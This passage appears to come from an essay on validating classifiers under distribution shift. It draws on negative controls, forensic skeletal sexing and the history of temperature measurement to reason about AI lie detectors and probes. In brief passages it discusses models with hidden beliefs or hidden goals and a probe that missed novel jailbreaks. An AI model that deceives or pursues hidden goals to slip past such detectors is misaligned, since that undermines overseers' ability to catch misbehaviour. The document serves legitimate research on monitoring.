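A negative control is a comparison that should show no difference unless something is wrong with the method. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010), in *Negative Controls*, argued that epidemiologists should use such controls as routinely as laboratory biologists do. For example, people who get a flu vaccine may differ from other people in ways that affect their health. *Spotlight influenza*, a study of elderly people in Finland, therefore compared vaccinated and unvaccinated people's hospital stays for respiratory infections outside the flu season. The vaccine shouldn't affect these stays, so a difference would suggest that the two groups differ in some other way.

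A good negative control must be unaffected by the property of interest but affected by the suspected bias in the same way as the main comparison (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, *Negative controls and how to use them*, 2026). Some of Cooney and colleagues' test questions for lie detectors are close to negative controls. They asked a model that secretly assumed the user was a woman whether it knew the user's age or hair colour. The model had no hidden belief about these, so it was honest when it said no. A detector that flags this answer as a lie may be reacting to the form of the question or the denial.

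A control that meets only the first condition can give false reassurance. An archaeologist might compare the left thigh bones from a cemetery with the right ones, since both sets come from the same people and must have the same sex ratio. But if everyone in the population was small, both sets would be equally small, and the control would show no difference even though the cut-off was wrong.

A null result in a negative control can also come from too little data or from two biases that cancel out. Researchers assume that the control and the main comparison have the same biases, but nobody can fully verify this. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers with negative controls, in which only 4.3% gave a reason for the assumption. A difference in a negative control is therefore a clearer result than no difference.

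### Typicality

The weakest check tests whether a case is typical of any group in the reference set. It can reject a goat's thigh bone, but it would pass the Nubian skulls that looked Hungarian.

The typicality check can fail badly, as it does for the invented cemetery with smaller bones. The men's thigh-bone heads there averaged 45 mm, halfway between the reference averages for women and men. A bone of that size has a typicality of 0.21 in either group, well above the usual limit of 0.05. Almost none of the men would fail the check, although the classifier gets half of them wrong. About a quarter of the women would fail, because their bones are smaller than nearly all those in the reference set. The classifier gets 99% of the women right, so most of the classifications the check rejected would be correct.

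Failing the typicality test is also ambiguous. Konigsberg and Frankenberg (2018) point out in *Typicality and Predictive Distributions in Discriminant Function Analysis* that skulls can be outliers for different reasons, and that typicality doesn't account for mixed ancestry. Typicalities can also be low because the reference set has too few skulls for the number of measurements. Siegel and Ousley note that this happened in Elliott and Collard's test of FORDISC, which used 56 measurements, more than the number of skulls in many of the reference groups.

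### Measuring heat beyond the thermometer

Scientists have sometimes had to extend a measure to conditions where nobody had a trusted standard. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher of science Hasok Chang studied how they did this for temperature. NYU's lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, summarise the main episodes.

Between 1733 and 1743, Johann Gmelin recorded a temperature of −120°F in Siberia. It was extremely cold, but the reading was too low because the mercury in his thermometer had frozen. To find the freezing point of mercury, Thomas Hutchins later put a mercury thermometer inside a cylinder of mercury. The surrounding mercury froze first, while the thermometer still worked, and he obtained −40°F.

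Even this result relied on the assumption that mercury contracts regularly until it freezes. In 1837, Claude Pouillet tested this assumption with instruments that worked differently. He measured the freezing point as −40.5°C (−40.9°F) with an electrical thermometer he had checked against the expansion of air. Six alcohol thermometers gave readings within half a degree of that.

High temperatures were harder to measure. In 1782, the potter Josiah Wedgwood proposed measuring a furnace's heat by how much a piece of clay shrank in it. According to the Royal Society (2023), unheated pieces fitted the widest part of a tapering brass gauge, and fired pieces fitted a narrower part. Wedgwood linked his scale to Fahrenheit's through the expansion of silver, which he could compare with mercury at lower temperatures and with clay at higher ones. He concluded that one of his degrees equalled 130 of Fahrenheit's.

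By this conversion, copper melted at 4,587°F. Other methods, such as those based on the expansion of metals or the melting of ice, gave results between 1,450°F and 2,548°F. The modern value is 1,984°F. Chang argues that each rival method was as poorly established at the time as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was their agreement with one another. They agreed only roughly, but Wedgwood's result was far above their range.

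Chang gives two conditions for extending a measure. The new results must fit what people already know about the property in the new conditions, and the old and new methods must agree where both work. One network classified a mark on a *Homo habilis* jaw as a wolf bite. That result fails the first condition, because wolves never lived in that part of Africa. Using DNA to sex skeletons meets both conditions. The results fit what biologists know about sex chromosomes, and they agree with the records for people whose sex is already known.

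Meeting both conditions still doesn't prove that a method is right. Wedgwood's silver scale overlapped with the mercury and clay scales, but nobody had shown that the three materials changed size at steady rates. Chang sees agreement between methods as a guide for improving them over time rather than as strict proof. For lie detectors, this process has barely begun. Probes, models that judge written reasoning and tests of behaviour could serve as different instruments, but they may all miss some of the same lies.

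### Whether only labels are enough

Researchers disagree about whether anything except labels can justify using a classifier on new data. Inskip and colleagues argue that archaeologists can't be sure of the sexes they assign unless they know how accurate the methods are in populations from other periods. The example of the two email accounts with identical messages supports this view.

Others accept a well-understood mechanism together with success under varied conditions. Steel's method for escaping the extrapolator's circle relies on this kind of evidence. Kramár and colleagues also needed their probe to work under conditions it wasn't trained on. They tested it on labeled data from those conditions, and the results show how much the labels matter.

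Four of the nine kinds of test data had no counterpart in the data used for training or setting the cut-offs. The selected probe did well on three of these but missed many of the fourth kind, newly generated jailbreaks. Its three successes on unfamiliar data were therefore a poor guide to how it would do on the fourth. Even if those three had been a random sample of all the shifts the probe would meet, the 95% upper bound on the share it would fail on, calculated with the exact formula behind the rule of three, would be 63%.

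The list of shifts may also be missing an important one. In 2018, Domínguez-Rodrigo and Baquedano noted in *Distinguishing butchery cut marks from crocodile bite marks through machine learning methods* that earlier methods had distinguished cut marks from most other marks. But those comparisons had largely or entirely left out crocodile marks, which can look very similar to cuts. FORDISC assigned Nubian skulls to Hungary, which also supports those who insist on labels.

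The height scores and the pelvis are evidence that understanding the mechanism can help. Because geneticists understand how children inherit variants, they could compare siblings to remove the effects of ancestry without knowing anyone's true genetic height. For the pelvis, the mechanism is childbirth, and tests on several populations have mostly confirmed its predictions.

Labels often depend on knowledge of a mechanism. For example, there is almost never a written record of the sex of a person who died in prehistory. Archaeologists accept labels based on DNA because they understand how sex chromosomes work and how ancient DNA decays. Someone who rejected all evidence from mechanisms would have to reject these labels too.

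The mechanism has to explain why the reading should follow the property in the new conditions, though, and people can be wrong about mechanisms, as doctors were about the drugs that suppress extra heartbeats. A mechanism is more convincing when tests with labels have confirmed its predictions in several very different populations, as they have for the pelvis. Nobody has a comparable explanation of why a probe should detect lies that arise in a new way, so the case for testing with labels is much stronger for probes.

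### What the claim requires

How much evidence someone needs also depends on the claim. Ranking cases for review requires the least evidence, because a shift that moves every score equally leaves the order unchanged, as in the cemetery with smaller bones.

A shift that affects some cases more than others can make even a ranking wrong. Borsboom's example is the question "What state are we in?", whose answer may depend on education as well as mental functioning. Since education varies within each language group, the question could distort the order of people in the same group. Similarly, a probe that averages its scores over a whole text would rank an attack too low if it were hidden in a long document.

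Researchers can also test Cooney and colleagues' weak hope, that lie detectors can help investigators find misbehaviour, with less evidence about beliefs. They can build a model that pursues a hidden goal and see whether the detector helps to catch it, without having to prove what the model believes.

Comparing groups requires more, but a classifier need not be perfect. Borsboom argues that the size of the bias should be judged relative to the difference in question. Suppose 75% of a cemetery appears to be female, and the method has made no errors on random samples of 60 women and 60 men from that cemetery. By the rule of three, it misclassifies at most about 5% of each sex. The true share of women is then between 74% and 79%, apart from sampling error in the count, so the surplus of women is real. If only 52% had appeared to be female, the same test could not have shown that women were in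 the majority.

A claim about one individual needs the strongest evidence. Errors in opposite directions may cancel out in a group's average, but as Borsboom points out, this doesn't help a misdiagnosed patient. The error rate may also be low across the whole target population but high among cases like the one in question. If someone needs to know the sex of a particular skeleton and only the skull survives, testing its DNA or tooth enamel is more useful than another study of how accurately skulls indicate sex on average.
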